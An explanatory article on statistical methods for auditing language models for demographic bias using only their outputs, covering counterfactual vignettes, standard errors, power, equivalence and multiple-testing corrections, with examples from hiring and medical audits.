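# Statistical audits of language models from their outputs alone

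## What an output audit is and where the method came from

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. Its developer trains it on a very large body of writing, which sets the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine its replies. Companies and researchers now try such models on job applications, credit files and psychiatric case descriptions. Many developers keep the training text private, so an outsider who wants to know whether a model favours one group of people over another can often only ask it questions and study the answers.

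An output audit is a statistical test of a model's behaviour that uses only the questions sent to the model and the answers it returns. The auditor usually writes vignettes, which are short cases such as a description of a patient with back pain. Each vignette has two versions, called a counterfactual pair, that differ only in the attribute under test, such as the patient's race. The auditor sends both versions of many vignettes to the model, often repeatedly, and looks for a tendency, meaning a difference between the versions in how often the model gives a particular answer, which persists across vignettes and runs.

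### Why one question has a rate of answers

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. Suppose a model answers "yes" to some question with probability 0.7, and an auditor wants to estimate that probability. One answer is poor evidence, because it could easily be "no". A hundred runs will return "yes" about 70 times, with a typical error of 4.6 percentage points, and a thousand runs reduce that error to 1.4 points.

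A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At zero, the software is supposed to take the most probable token every time. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, used zero in an audit of hiring decisions and treated each decision as deterministic, although answers can still vary somewhat at zero. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, also used zero, but two of the services they queried added randomness that they could not switch off. McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, chose 0.1 because several providers do not guarantee identical answers at zero. They then ran 192 vignettes at both 0 and 0.1 on eight model configurations, and the diagnoses agreed in 97.5% of 1,536 comparisons.

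A low temperature removes most of the noise from a model's answers, but also some of the information. Near zero, a model with a 51% probability of answering "yes" returns the same word as one with a 99% probability. An auditor working near zero therefore has to measure the rate across many different cases, because repeating one case shows very little.

Suppose a model recommends a drug in 30 of 100 runs for one group of patients and in 20 of 100 for another group with the same symptoms. Once the auditor has ruled out chance, the ten-point gap shows that the model treats the groups differently, but not which group it treats wrongly. To judge that, the auditor needs a baseline, which is a rate to compare the model's rates against. Over-recommendation means recommending something more often than a stated baseline, and under-recommendation means recommending it less often. With a baseline of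 20%, the model over-recommends the drug to the first group. With a baseline of 30%, it under-recommends the drug to the second group, and with 40%, it under-recommends to both. The section on emergency decisions discusses the choice of baseline.

### Turning answers into data

Auditors usually write a program that questions the model through an API, the interface that lets software exchange messages with it, rather than typing into a chat window. Each request contains the question and settings such as the temperature, and the reply contains the model's text. Free text is hard to count, so a judge, either a person or a second language model, has to sort the answers into categories. The section on psychiatric drugs shows how this sorting can go wrong. Many auditors avoid the problem by restricting the possible answers in advance.

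The simplest restriction is a forced choice. Gao and colleagues instructed each model to act as a hiring manager and to reply with a single word, "yes" or "no", on whether to call the applicant. Their program took the first "yes" or "no" in the reply and excluded replies that contained neither. McCalla and colleagues asked only for the name of one psychiatric diagnosis, because free answers differ between model families in length and hedging, and an auditor could mistake these differences for differences in diagnosis. They acknowledge that allowing only one diagnosis per case may enlarge the gaps between groups, since giving one diagnosis more often means giving another less often. The direction of a gap is more reliable than its size, because both members of a pair face the same restriction.

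Numeric ratings allow finer distinctions, but someone still has to choose a cut-off to turn a score into a decision. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, had models score applicants for teaching posts from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely hire"). In the original applications, before the researchers altered any names, Black and Hispanic applicants received a 5 more often than White applicants did. White applicants more often received at least a 4, and at a cut-off of 3 the groups passed at nearly equal rates. These estimates are imprecise, but they show how an auditor could report opposite findings from the same scores by choosing a different cut-off.

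With structured fields, the API enforces the format. The auditor supplies a schema, which lists named fields and the type of value each may hold, and the model returns text that fits it, as Anthropic's *Structured outputs* describes. The API does this through constrained decoding, in which software rules out tokens that would break the schema as the model generates text. Anthropic presents this as a guarantee against missing fields and replies that a program cannot read. It does not guarantee that the answer is correct.

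Some APIs also return token probabilities, which reduce the need to repeat requests. According to OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a developer can request the logarithm of the probability of each token in the reply, along with up to five of the most likely tokens at each position. For a one-word answer, a logarithm of −0.357 next to "yes" means a probability of 0.7, which an auditor would otherwise need hundreds of requests to estimate. These probabilities are not always available. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for the same API, says that support for settings differs between models, particularly the newer reasoning models, which generate intermediate working before they answer. A user's post on OpenAI's forum, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, reports that GPT-5.1 returned an empty list of probabilities whenever structured fields were on, while the older GPT-4.1 returned them.

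Vohra and Ravikiran measured how much the format of a request affects a model's verdict. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that the same models favoured minority applicants when rating them singly but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five models, using job applications, credit files and emergency cases in which only the name signalled race and gender. Each model rated the cases, made yes-or-no decisions on them, and ranked them in groups of four. The study did not find the same reversal, and none of its 36 planned comparisons between groups remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. A small rating advantage for Black-sounding names in hiring, 0.047 points on the five-point scale, came close.

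Being listed first raised a candidate's ranking by 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect in the rankings was 0.049 standard deviations. The data are too imprecise to show that order matters more than demographics, but an auditor who always listed the White applicant first could easily have produced a false racial gap. It is therefore safer to rotate the order, keep the format the same within each pair, and claim a result only for the formats tested.

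### Field experiments with matched applications

The counterfactual pair is much older than language models. Economists struggle to detect discrimination in hiring because employers know more about applicants than researchers do. If two workers look alike in a survey and one earns less, the employer may have discriminated, or may have seen something the survey left out.

One response was to send trained actors to real job interviews in pairs, one White and one from a minority. These audit studies also had weaknesses. Coaching could not make two people identical, and the actors knew the purpose of the study and could influence the outcome, even unintentionally. Actors were also expensive, so samples were small and one badly matched pair could largely determine the result. Correspondence tests, which researchers had used in the United Kingdom since about 1970, replaced the actors with written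 applications.

In the best-known example, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 invented résumés between July 2001 and May 2002. They picked names that Massachusetts birth records showed to be distinctive of White or African-American families, then checked whether members of the public in Chicago associated the names with a race. They dropped a few, including Maurice and Jerome, that many people did not. Most employers received two stronger and two weaker résumés, and one of each kind, chosen at random, had an African-American name.

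Résumés with White names received callbacks 9.65% of the time and those with African-American names 6.45%, a ratio of 1.5 to 1. Because the names were assigned at random, only the names can explain the gap. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for White names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for African-American names, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged three limits of their study. It measured callbacks rather than job offers, some employers may not have noticed the name or connected it with race, and people with distinctive names do not represent everyone in their group. The last two limits also apply to audits that put names into a prompt.

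### What changes when the subject is a model

Gaebler and colleagues applied almost the same design to language models. They made eight versions of each of 801 real applications to a Texas school district, one for every combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two genders, by replacing names, pronouns and similar clues. They also asked the models to state the race and gender of each invented applicant, and in most cases the answer matched the intended identity more than 90% of the time. The eight models generally gave somewhat higher scores to women than to men, and to Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants than to White ones.

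An auditor can give a model the same case twice with only one attribute changed. Bertrand and Mullainathan could not do this with employers, who would have noticed the same résumé arriving under two names, so they sent each employer four different résumés and relied on random assignment to even out the differences. A model's first answer cannot affect its second, because each API request starts afresh unless the auditor includes earlier exchanges in it. Large audits are also easier to run on models. Gao and colleagues gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications, about five times the number of résumés Bertrand and Mullainathan sent in total.

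Across 24,024 pairs, GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, answered "yes" for only the White-sounding name in 953 and for only the Black-sounding name in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of White-sounding names. Most later models in the panel favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points, and the rest showed no significant gap in either direction.

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers caused the reversal by changing alignment training, the later stage of training in which they steer a model towards answers they consider desirable. This is plausible, but a change in the underlying training text could have produced the same pattern, and the answers alone cannot show which explanation is right. McCalla and colleagues rightly say that if two members of a pair receive different diagnoses, the demographic change caused the difference, but the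 design cannot show why the model responded to it. If the answers vary randomly, a single pair can differ by chance, so the causal claim applies only to rates over many pairs.

A finding of no difference also needs careful interpretation. Gaebler and colleagues imagine a system that deletes names and pronouns before scoring an application. It would pass any test that varies only names, yet an applicant's race or gender could still affect the score through other details in the file. Another weakness is that models often recognize an experiment, whereas Bertrand and Mullainathan's employers had no reason to suspect one. Vohra and Ravikiran asked models an open question about the purpose of an earlier request. The models described side-by-side comparisons of identical applications as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time, compared with 2% when the applications also differed in quality.

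Researchers have since extended the method from hiring to medicine. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes its audit of pain treatment as part of a line of research that began with résumés. Most of the cases in the following sections are medical.

### The argument that algorithms are easier to audit than people

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan et al., 2019) argues that audits should work better on software than on employers because discrimination by software is easier to prove in court. A manager accused of discrimination may lie, or may not know why one applicant seemed better than another. Anyone with access to an algorithm can change one characteristic of an applicant, run the algorithm again and see whether the decision changes, even though reading the code will not reveal how it will decide.

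In the less often quoted second half of their argument, Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish the screener, which scores applicants, from the trainer, which builds the screener from data. A gap between groups can come from the outcome the designers chose for the trainer to predict, the information they gave it, or the training procedure, including the sample of past cases. With records of all three, an investigator can trace a gap to its source or conclude that it reflects differences that predate the algorithm.

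They illustrate the point with an imaginary property company that hires few women. Experts vary the applicant's gender and find that the screener treats men and women alike. The experts then discover that the designers had it predict sales in the first year of employment, which disadvantages women, and that predicting sales over two years would not. An output audit could show that the screener treats men and women alike, but the experts needed the training records to discover the problem with what it predicted.

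Kleinberg and colleagues argued that the benefits arrive only if the law requires firms to store every component of an algorithm, including the training data, and to let others examine and experiment with it. They warned that without such safeguards, detecting discrimination could become harder than it already is. An output audit of a commercial language model can still use the kind of experiments they described, but it cannot trace the causes of what it finds.

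The fit is also loose because they wrote about screening algorithms trained to predict a stated outcome. A general language model will rate job applicants even though nobody trained it on rated applicants or chose a measure of success for it, which is why Gaebler and colleagues consider it closer to a human evaluator. Even full records might not allow as clear an attribution as in the property company's case.

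### Three levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) defines kinds of access that an auditor can have to a model. With black-box access, the auditor can query the model and read its answers, but cannot see its weights, internal activity or training data. With white-box access, the auditor can read the weights and the activations, which are the values the model computes while it processes a question, and can also train the model further to see what behavior emerges. Outside-the-box access covers the model's training data, source code and documentation, the results of the developer's own tests, and details of how people use the model.

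Casper and colleagues also recognise a grey area of partial access to a model's inner workings, in which they include access to token probabilities. An auditor who uses these probabilities therefore has slightly more than black-box access, even if the probabilities come through the same API as the text. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits. The later section on concealed tendencies discusses the evidence on this dispute.

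A researcher can have white-box access to a model without outside-the-box access. Some developers publish a model's weights but keep its training text private. Researchers can then examine every weight but cannot do training data inspection, which means searching, counting or reading the text a model was trained on in order to explain or predict its behaviour.

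## A worked audit: does a model recommend one drug more often to one group?

This section uses an invented audit with simple numbers. An auditor wants to know whether a model recommends a certain drug more often to patients in group B than in group A. The auditor writes 200 vignettes, each in two versions that differ only in the patient's group. The auditor gives the model each version 10 times and asks for a "yes" or a "no", which produces 4,000 answers. The model recommends the drug in 40% of the answers for group A (800 of 2,000) and 46% of those for group B (920 of 2,000).

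### The quantity to estimate

Each vignette has two unknown probabilities of a "yes", one for each version. The true difference for a vignette is the group B probability minus the group A probability, and the audit estimates the mean of these differences. The auditor subtracts the observed group A rate from the observed group B rate within each vignette and averages the 200 results, which gives 6 percentage points.

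Subtracting 40% from 46% gives the same answer here because every version has 10 runs. The two methods can give different answers when some responses are missing or the groups appear in different cases. Vohra and Ravikiran ran into this problem when they reran part of their hiring audit with reworded instructions. Black-sounding names seemed to be rated 0.32 points lower than White-sounding names, but the two groups of names had appeared on different applications in that subset. On shared applications, the difference was about 0.01 points.

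### The naive standard error and the correct one

A standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. The textbook formula for two percentages treats all 4,000 answers as independent:

√(0.40 × 0.60 / 2,000 + 0.46 × 0.54 / 2,000) = 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points.

The 6-point gap is 3.8 times this error (z = 3.8). If the model treated the groups alike, a gap at least this large would appear in about one in 8,000 audits.

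This is too optimistic, because ten answers about one patient with back pain are mostly evidence about that patient. If the auditor had happened to write a different 200 vignettes, the average gap would have been different too, and the textbook formula leaves much of that uncertainty out. The correct variance, which is the square of the standard error, is

Var = (τ² + 2σ²/m) / V

where V is the number of vignettes and m the number of runs per version. The term τ² is the variance of the true differences between vignettes. In the invented audit it is 0.09, a standard deviation of 30 points, so the model might favour group B by 50 points in one vignette and group A by 20 in another. The term σ² is the average variance of a single answer within a vignette, here 0.15. Averaging over m runs divides it by m, and it counts twice because each difference involves two versions.

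With these values the variance is (0.09 + 0.03) / 200 = 0.0006, and the standard error is 2.4 points. The 95% confidence interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from about 1 to 11 points. A gap this large would now arise by chance in about one in 70 audits. The 4,000 answers give only as much precision as about 1,600 independent answers would.

An auditor can calculate the same standard error without knowing τ² or σ², by dividing the standard deviation of the 200 observed differences (about 35 points) by the square root of 200. The formula that uses τ² and σ² is mainly useful for planning. It is a version of one that Miller (2024) derived in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* for comparing two models on the same questions.

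The mistake can be much larger than in this example. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, ran each model 6,750 times on 225 vignettes at a temperature of zero. The repeated answers were nearly identical, so counting them as independent would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages sway a model's judgments, applied a standard correction for related observations, which reduced 8,387 scores to an effective sample of about 870.

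Pairing reduces the standard error. Some vignettes describe patients who plainly need the drug, so both versions get high rates, and subtracting one rate from the other removes much of the variation between cases. If the auditor had written 200 vignettes for group A and a separate 200 for group B, with the same spread of rates, the standard error would have been 3.3 points and the interval would have included zero.

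### What the interval refers to

An auditor who cares only about these 200 vignettes can drop τ² from the formula, because no other vignettes could have been chosen. The standard error then falls to 1.2 points, which is even smaller than the naive one. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, makes the same distinction between a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions and its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Both are legitimate quantities to estimate, but they need different error bars. Most auditors want to draw conclusions about patients outside their test set, so they need the larger standard error, which includes τ².

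That wider population is partly hypothetical. Miller's formulas treat the questions as random draws from an infinite, unseen supply, but the auditor wrote them. The interval of 1 to 11 points therefore applies to other vignettes the auditor might have written in the same way. Extending it to real patients requires a further argument.

The vignettes may also be related to one another. If the auditor produced 200 of them by varying the age and symptoms in 20 basic stories, the independent units are the 20 stories, and the standard error has to be calculated from the differences between stories. Miller calculated standard errors with and without this kind of correction for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. The standard error was 1.34 points when the calculation allowed for shared passages and 0.44 when it did not.

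The formula also does not cover the auditor's other choices, such as the wording of the instruction and, for free-text answers, the judge. In two applications, one on safety and one on political ideology, Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that conventional standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than standard errors that included such choices. Adding vignettes does not reduce this part of the uncertainty; it only narrows the interval around the result that the chosen wording produces.

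### More vignettes or more repeats

The auditor could have used the same 4,000 requests differently. The table applies the formula to five designs, and its last column gives the chance that each design would detect a true gap of 6 points at the usual 5% level.

| Vignettes | Runs per version | Answers | Standard error (points) | Chance of detecting a 6-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 400 | 4.4 | 27% |
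| 200 | 10 | 4,000 | 2.4 | 69% |
| 200 | 100 | 40,000 | 2.2 | 79% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 4,000 | 1.5 | 97% |
| 2,000 | 1 | 4,000 | 1.4 | 99% |

Using 2,000 vignettes with one run per version keeps the API bill the same and reduces the error from 2.4 to 1.4 points. If the observed gap were again 6 points, the interval would be about 3 to 9 points. In the formula, fixing the total number of answers at T makes V equal to T/2m, so the variance is 2(mτ² + 2σ²)/T, which is smallest when m is 1. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the same rule for a different measurement, assuming that new prompts cost nothing.

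That assumption often fails in medicine, where a physician may have to write or check every vignette. Once the auditor has used all the available vignettes, repeats are worthwhile. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared over a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that random variation between repeated answers usually contributed more noise than the choice of questions. This is consistent with the advice to avoid repeats, because the invented audit has the same property. With one run per version, repeated answers contribute 0.30 to the variance and the choice of vignettes 0.09. Ten runs cut the error on 200 vignettes from 4.4 to 2.4 points. A hundred runs cut it only to 2.2, and no number of runs can bring it below 2.1.

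Tests on real benchmarks support spreading outputs across prompts. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, Messing found that asking every question three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those from a plan that added new questions first and then new wordings. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) divided 1,100 outputs per model between new tasks and repeats on a coding benchmark. Their intervals were narrower on average than those from uniform random sampling in 15 of 16 model configurations, by a median of 30.6%.

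Lowering the temperature can remove σ², but Miller advises against it unless the auditor wants to study the model at that temperature. At temperatures near zero, a vignette with rates of 45% and 55% turns into one with rates of 0% and 100%. This turns noise within vignettes into variation between them, which repeats cannot reduce. In Miller's example, where probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the variance between questions triples.

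### Why counting changed answers misleads

Some auditors report a flip rate, the share of cases in which the answer changes when only the patient's group changes. This rate is hard to interpret because answers also vary when the same prompt is repeated. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested a clinical agent, a model that works through a case in stages such as triage, ordering tests and prescribing. They ran each of 16 vignettes ten times with identical wording. The agent's action differed in 8.7% of the comparisons between identical runs, ranging from 2.2% for escalation to intensive care to 17.9% for caution about controlled substances. Across six models, the overall figure ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

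Bellibatlu and colleagues also worked out that, for a yes-or-no action, the expected flip rate equals the background rate (how often identical runs differ, averaged over the two versions) plus the square of the effect. If changing the group raises the probability of a drug by 10 points, the flip rate is only one point above the background rate. A flip rate no higher than the background rate is therefore poor evidence of fairness.

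In the invented audit with 2,000 vignettes, identical reruns would disagree 30% of the time, and changing the group would raise this to about 39%. Nearly all of the increase comes from vignettes where the group affects the recommendation in one direction or the other. The average gap of 6 percentage points accounts for less than half a percentage point of it.

Unlike a flip rate, the McNemar test accounts for which group each changed answer favours. The auditor sets aside every vignette in which both versions received the same answer. Suppose 788 vignettes remain, and the model recommended the drug only to the group B patient in 454 of them and only to the group A patient in 334. If the group made no difference, each of the 788 would be equally likely to favour either patient. The test statistic is (454 − 334)/√788, or 4.3, far larger than expected by chance. The test can still miss a model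 that favours group B in half of the vignettes and group A in the other half, because the two effects cancel.

### Mixed-effects logistic regression

Published audits often have more complicated data than this, with several groups, several models and missing answers. Their usual tool is mixed-effects logistic regression. For the invented audit, the equation is

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ × B + u + w × B

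where p is the probability of a "yes" and B is 1 for group B and 0 for group A. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, the probability of a "yes" divided by the probability of a "no". The coefficients β₀ and β₁ are the same for all vignettes. The terms u and w differ from one vignette to the next, and the software estimates how widely they vary. A vignette with a high u describes a patient who is likely to get the drug in either group, while w allows the effect of the group to be larger in some vignettes than in others.

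Many audits leave out w. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* (Saravi, Winkler and colleagues, 2026), for example, included only a term like u for each of its 705 dental X-rays. Leaving out w treats the group's effect as the same in every case, which can make the standard error too small. In a linear version of the invented audit, the standard error would be about 1.3 points instead of the correct 2.4.

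The regression gives an odds ratio, which is e raised to the power β₁. The odds of a recommendation are 0.40/0.60 = 0.67 for group A and 0.46/0.54 = 0.85 for group B, so the pooled odds ratio is 1.28. The regression's odds ratio would usually be somewhat further from 1, because it compares the groups within a single vignette, and pooling vignettes with very different rates moves the ratio toward 1.

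Odds ratios are easy to misread as ratios of probabilities. Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, gave ten models 100 invented cases, each presented once without a patient description and once with each of 33 descriptions, and asked four questions about every version. The models were more likely to recommend a mental health assessment for Black patients without housing than for patients with no description (odds ratio 1.63, 95% interval 1.33 to 1.99). That ratio would mean an increase from 10% to 15% or from 50% to 62%, depending on the starting rate, so readers need that rate to know how many patients are affected.

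Keller and colleagues applied these regressions to results from 22 language models and three benchmarks. Compared with simple averages, the regressions gave similar estimates of performance on the wider population of questions, with less uncertainty, but they required more assumptions about the data.

### Planning an audit that can find something

The power of an audit is its chance of detecting a true gap of a given size, and auditors usually aim for 80%. The smallest gap that an audit can detect with 80% power is 2.8 standard errors, the sum of 1.96 for the 5% significance level and 0.84 for the 80% power. The original design can therefore detect gaps as small as about 7 points, and the design with 2,000 vignettes can detect gaps as small as about 4 points.

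The auditor can also turn the formula around to find how many vignettes a study needs:

V = 2.8² × (τ² + 2σ²/m) / gap²

Detecting a gap of 3 points takes about 3,400 vignettes with one run per version, or 6,800 answers. With ten runs per version, it takes about 1,050 vignettes but 21,000 answers. The choice depends on whether vignettes or answers cost more. The auditor also needs rough values of τ² and σ² in advance. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends taking them from a pilot with the language model rather than from studies of people, whose answers vary more.

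Small audits have very little power. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), which concerns brand recommendations, simulated a comparison of two conditions with one prompt, one model and five runs per condition. One standard test, the Mann-Whitney test, detected even a large effect only 15% to 19% of the time, and another, Welch's t-test, 17% to 23% of the time.

Low power also means that significant results tend to overstate the true gap. In the original design, only gaps of 4.8 points or more are significant. If the true gap were 3 points, the audit would detect it 23% of the time, and each time would overstate it by at least 60%. If auditors published only their significant results, the gaps reported in the literature would therefore tend to be too large.

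### Claiming that there is no difference

Suppose the auditor tests a second model with the original design and finds a gap of 1.5 points, with a 95% interval from −3.3 to 6.3 points. This gap is well within the noise, but the audit cannot rule out a gap as large as the one in the first model. With this design, many gaps that would matter to patients would also be within the noise.

Before claiming that a difference is negligible, the auditor has to state how large a difference would matter. This margin is a clinical judgement, and the auditor should fix it before seeing the data. If the margin is 5 percentage points in either direction, the equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. One has to reject a gap of 5 points or more in favour of group B, and the other a gap of 5 points or more in favour of group A. Both tests reject exactly when the 90% confidence interval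 for the gap lies between −5 and +5 points.

With 200 vignettes, that interval runs from −2.5 to 5.5 points, so the second model fails the equivalence test. With 2,000 vignettes and the same gap, it would run from −0.8 to 3.8, and the auditor could claim equivalence within 5 points. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used the same 5-point margin to compare eight language models and repeated the tests at 3 and 7 points, so readers can see how much the conclusion depends on the margin.

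Another option is to report the smallest margin the data would support, here 3.8 points for the larger audit. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) did this so that its result would not depend on a margin the researcher chose. It tested for equivalence because, with more than 11,000 paired trials, even an effect too small to matter in practice would be statistically significant. In Saravi and colleagues' dental audit, for example, several demographic effects had p-values below 0.001, yet every shift on the ordinal scales was less than 6% of the distance between neighbouring categories.

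Equivalence tests also make Vohra and Ravikiran's null result more informative. Vohra and Ravikiran took their margins from the gaps in the earlier charity study. After collecting more rankings in hiring, they could exclude a penalty for Black-sounding names larger than 0.052 places, which is below their margin of 0.067. They could not exclude penalties below 0.132 places in lending or 0.232 in emergency triage, so the lack of a significant effect in those two settings is weak evidence against a penalty of the published size.

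They also planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings to see whether the analysis would find them. It estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08, but the interval for the smaller one included zero. This kind of check takes little effort and can reveal errors in the auditor's program as well as a shortage of data.

### Testing many groups and many outcomes

Requests cost little, so auditors rarely stop at one comparison. An audit of 33 patient groups and 10 outcomes has 330 tests. At the 5% level, about 16 of them would look significant even if the model treated every group identically. An auditor who reported only those 16 would appear to have found many biases.

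The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of tests, so a result counts only if its p-value (the probability of a gap at least this large if no true gap existed) is below 0.00015. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm under 5%, but it misses many real differences. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is more lenient. It keeps the expected share of false alarms among the reported results at 5% or less when the tests are independent or positively related in certain ways.

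The auditor sorts the 330 p-values from smallest to largest and gives each one its own threshold, equal to its rank times 0.05/330. Suppose the list begins like this and all the later p-values exceed their thresholds:

| Rank | p-value | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00002 | 0.00015 |
| 2 | 0.00010 | 0.00030 |
| 3 | 0.00041 | 0.00045 |
| 4 | 0.00068 | 0.00061 |
| 5 | 0.00071 | 0.00076 |
| 6 | 0.00130 | 0.00091 |

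The auditor then finds the last p-value at or below its threshold, here at rank 5, and reports every result up to that rank, including the one at rank 4, which missed its own threshold. The Bonferroni correction would have kept only the top two. Levartovsky and colleagues used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure in their gastroenterology audit, where 33 descriptions and four questions make 132 comparisons, enough for six or seven false alarms at the uncorrected 5% level.

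Correcting for multiple tests can't fix p-values computed from the wrong standard error. In the invented audit, the naive calculation gives a p-value of 0.00012, which would remain significant even after a Bonferroni correction for 330 tests. The correct p-value is 0.014, which would remain significant under Benjamini-Hochberg only if more than 90 other results also had small p-values.

The correction has to cover every comparison the auditor made, including those with uninteresting results. For this reason, the software package *evalci* (2026) automatically applies it to all pairs of models. Auditors can also choose their tests before collecting data, or name one test as primary. Vohra and Ravikiran did both, with one primary test and 36 planned comparisons.

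If the auditor in this invented example named the drug and the two groups in advance, there is reasonably good evidence that the model recommends the drug more often to group B, on vignettes of this kind and with this wording. The size of the gap remains uncertain, since anything from 1 to 11 points fits the data. If the auditor picked the comparison because it was the most striking of 330, they should treat the result as tentative and repeat the comparison on new vignettes.

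### Testing whole answers

A model may give both patients the drug but explain it differently, add a warning for one of them or suggest further tests. Yes-or-no answers miss this. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, proposed a test for complete answers, which they call distribution-based perturbation analysis. It compares a prompt with a changed version of the same prompt:

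1. The auditor collects a number of answers to each version, say 20.
2. A separate program, called an embedding model, turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings have similar lists. The auditor can then calculate a similarity score for any two answers.
3. The auditor calculates the scores for all pairs of answers to the original prompt, which show how much the model varies by itself, and the scores for all pairs made up of one original and one changed answer.
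4. A standard measure of distance between two distributions, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, compares the two sets of scores. It is zero if they have the same distribution and grows as they move apart. This is the effect size.
5. The auditor pools the 40 answers, splits them at random into two groups of 20 and recalculates the effect size, many times over. The p-value is roughly the share of random splits that give an effect at least as large as the real one.

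The last step needs no further requests to the model. It works because, if changing the prompt had no effect, the labels "original" and "changed" would be arbitrary, and any other split of the outputs would be just as likely.

Rauba and colleagues tried the test on a healthcare question, to which they added instructions such as "Act as a doctor" or "Act as a comedian". They expected the medical roles not to change the answers and the other roles to change them. GPT-4's and GPT-3.5's answers did not change significantly for any of the four medical roles, but did in five of eight tests with the other roles. Smaller models fit the expected pattern less well. Gemma-2-9B's answers changed significantly for a doctor, a nurse and a medical practitioner, but not for a comedian or a child.

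In another experiment, the researchers altered patient records before asking models for advice on cardiovascular disease. A good model ignores irrelevant changes, such as a new name, and responds to relevant ones, such as a cholesterol level that moves the patient into another risk category. Phi-3 did best when the researchers accepted a false alarm rate of 1%, and Mistral-7B did best at 5%.

For an audit of drug recommendations, the test is a useful supplement but a poor replacement. A significant result shows that the answers changed, but not which group the change favours. The result also depends on the embedding model, which may give "prescribe the drug" and "do not prescribe the drug" similar numbers because they share most of their words. The test applies to one prompt at a time, so an auditor still has to repeat it across many vignettes to establish a tendency, and correct for the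 number of tests.

*Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025), by the same researchers, applies the idea to single words. It replaces each word of a prompt with close alternatives and measures how far the answers move. In one of its examples, the answer to a request for legal advice was sensitive to the person's name. The method could help an auditor decide which attributes deserve a full study. An auditor can also use the basic test with the prompt fixed and the model changed, which the later section on changing models covers.

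### Choosing the next question from earlier answers

All the designs so far fix the questions in advance. An auditor who must pay for each request, or can make only a limited number, may do better by choosing each batch of questions based on earlier answers. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) developed such a method, BAFA (Bounded Active Fairness Auditor), in *Audit Me If You Can*.

Their method measures a difference in accuracy between groups, so it needs a pool of texts with known correct labels. For each group, the auditor measures how often the model scores a text that has some property, such as being toxic, above one that lacks it. This frequency, called the AUC, is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. The audit estimates the difference in AUC between two groups.

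After a first batch of requests, BAFA trains two small language models on the auditor's computer. Both must reproduce the scores collected so far to within a set tolerance, but one is trained to make the gap between the groups as large as possible and the other to make it as small as possible. The true gap should lie between these extremes. The program then finds the texts on which the two small models disagree most, sends them to the model under audit, and retrains the pair with the new scores. The extremes move closer together with each round. When they are close enough, the auditor stops and takes the midpoint as the estimate.

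Hartmann and colleagues first tested BAFA on a hate speech detector they had built to have a gap of about 0.14. BAFA needed 144 requests to bring the average error down to 0.02, while random sampling balanced across groups needed 5,956. They then audited GPT-4.1-mini on inferring occupations from short biographies of men and women. BAFA needed 340 requests, while balanced random sampling needed 1,748.

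The saving on the commercial model was thus about fivefold, much smaller than the 41-fold saving on the detector. When a looser error of 0.05 was acceptable, the saving shrank further, to 148 requests against 212. During the first 100 to 120 requests, BAFA was less accurate than random sampling, probably because the small models were too different from GPT-4.1-mini. The true gaps in this test were only about 0.02 to 0.045, so an auditor would need an error below 0.02 to be sure of the smaller ones.

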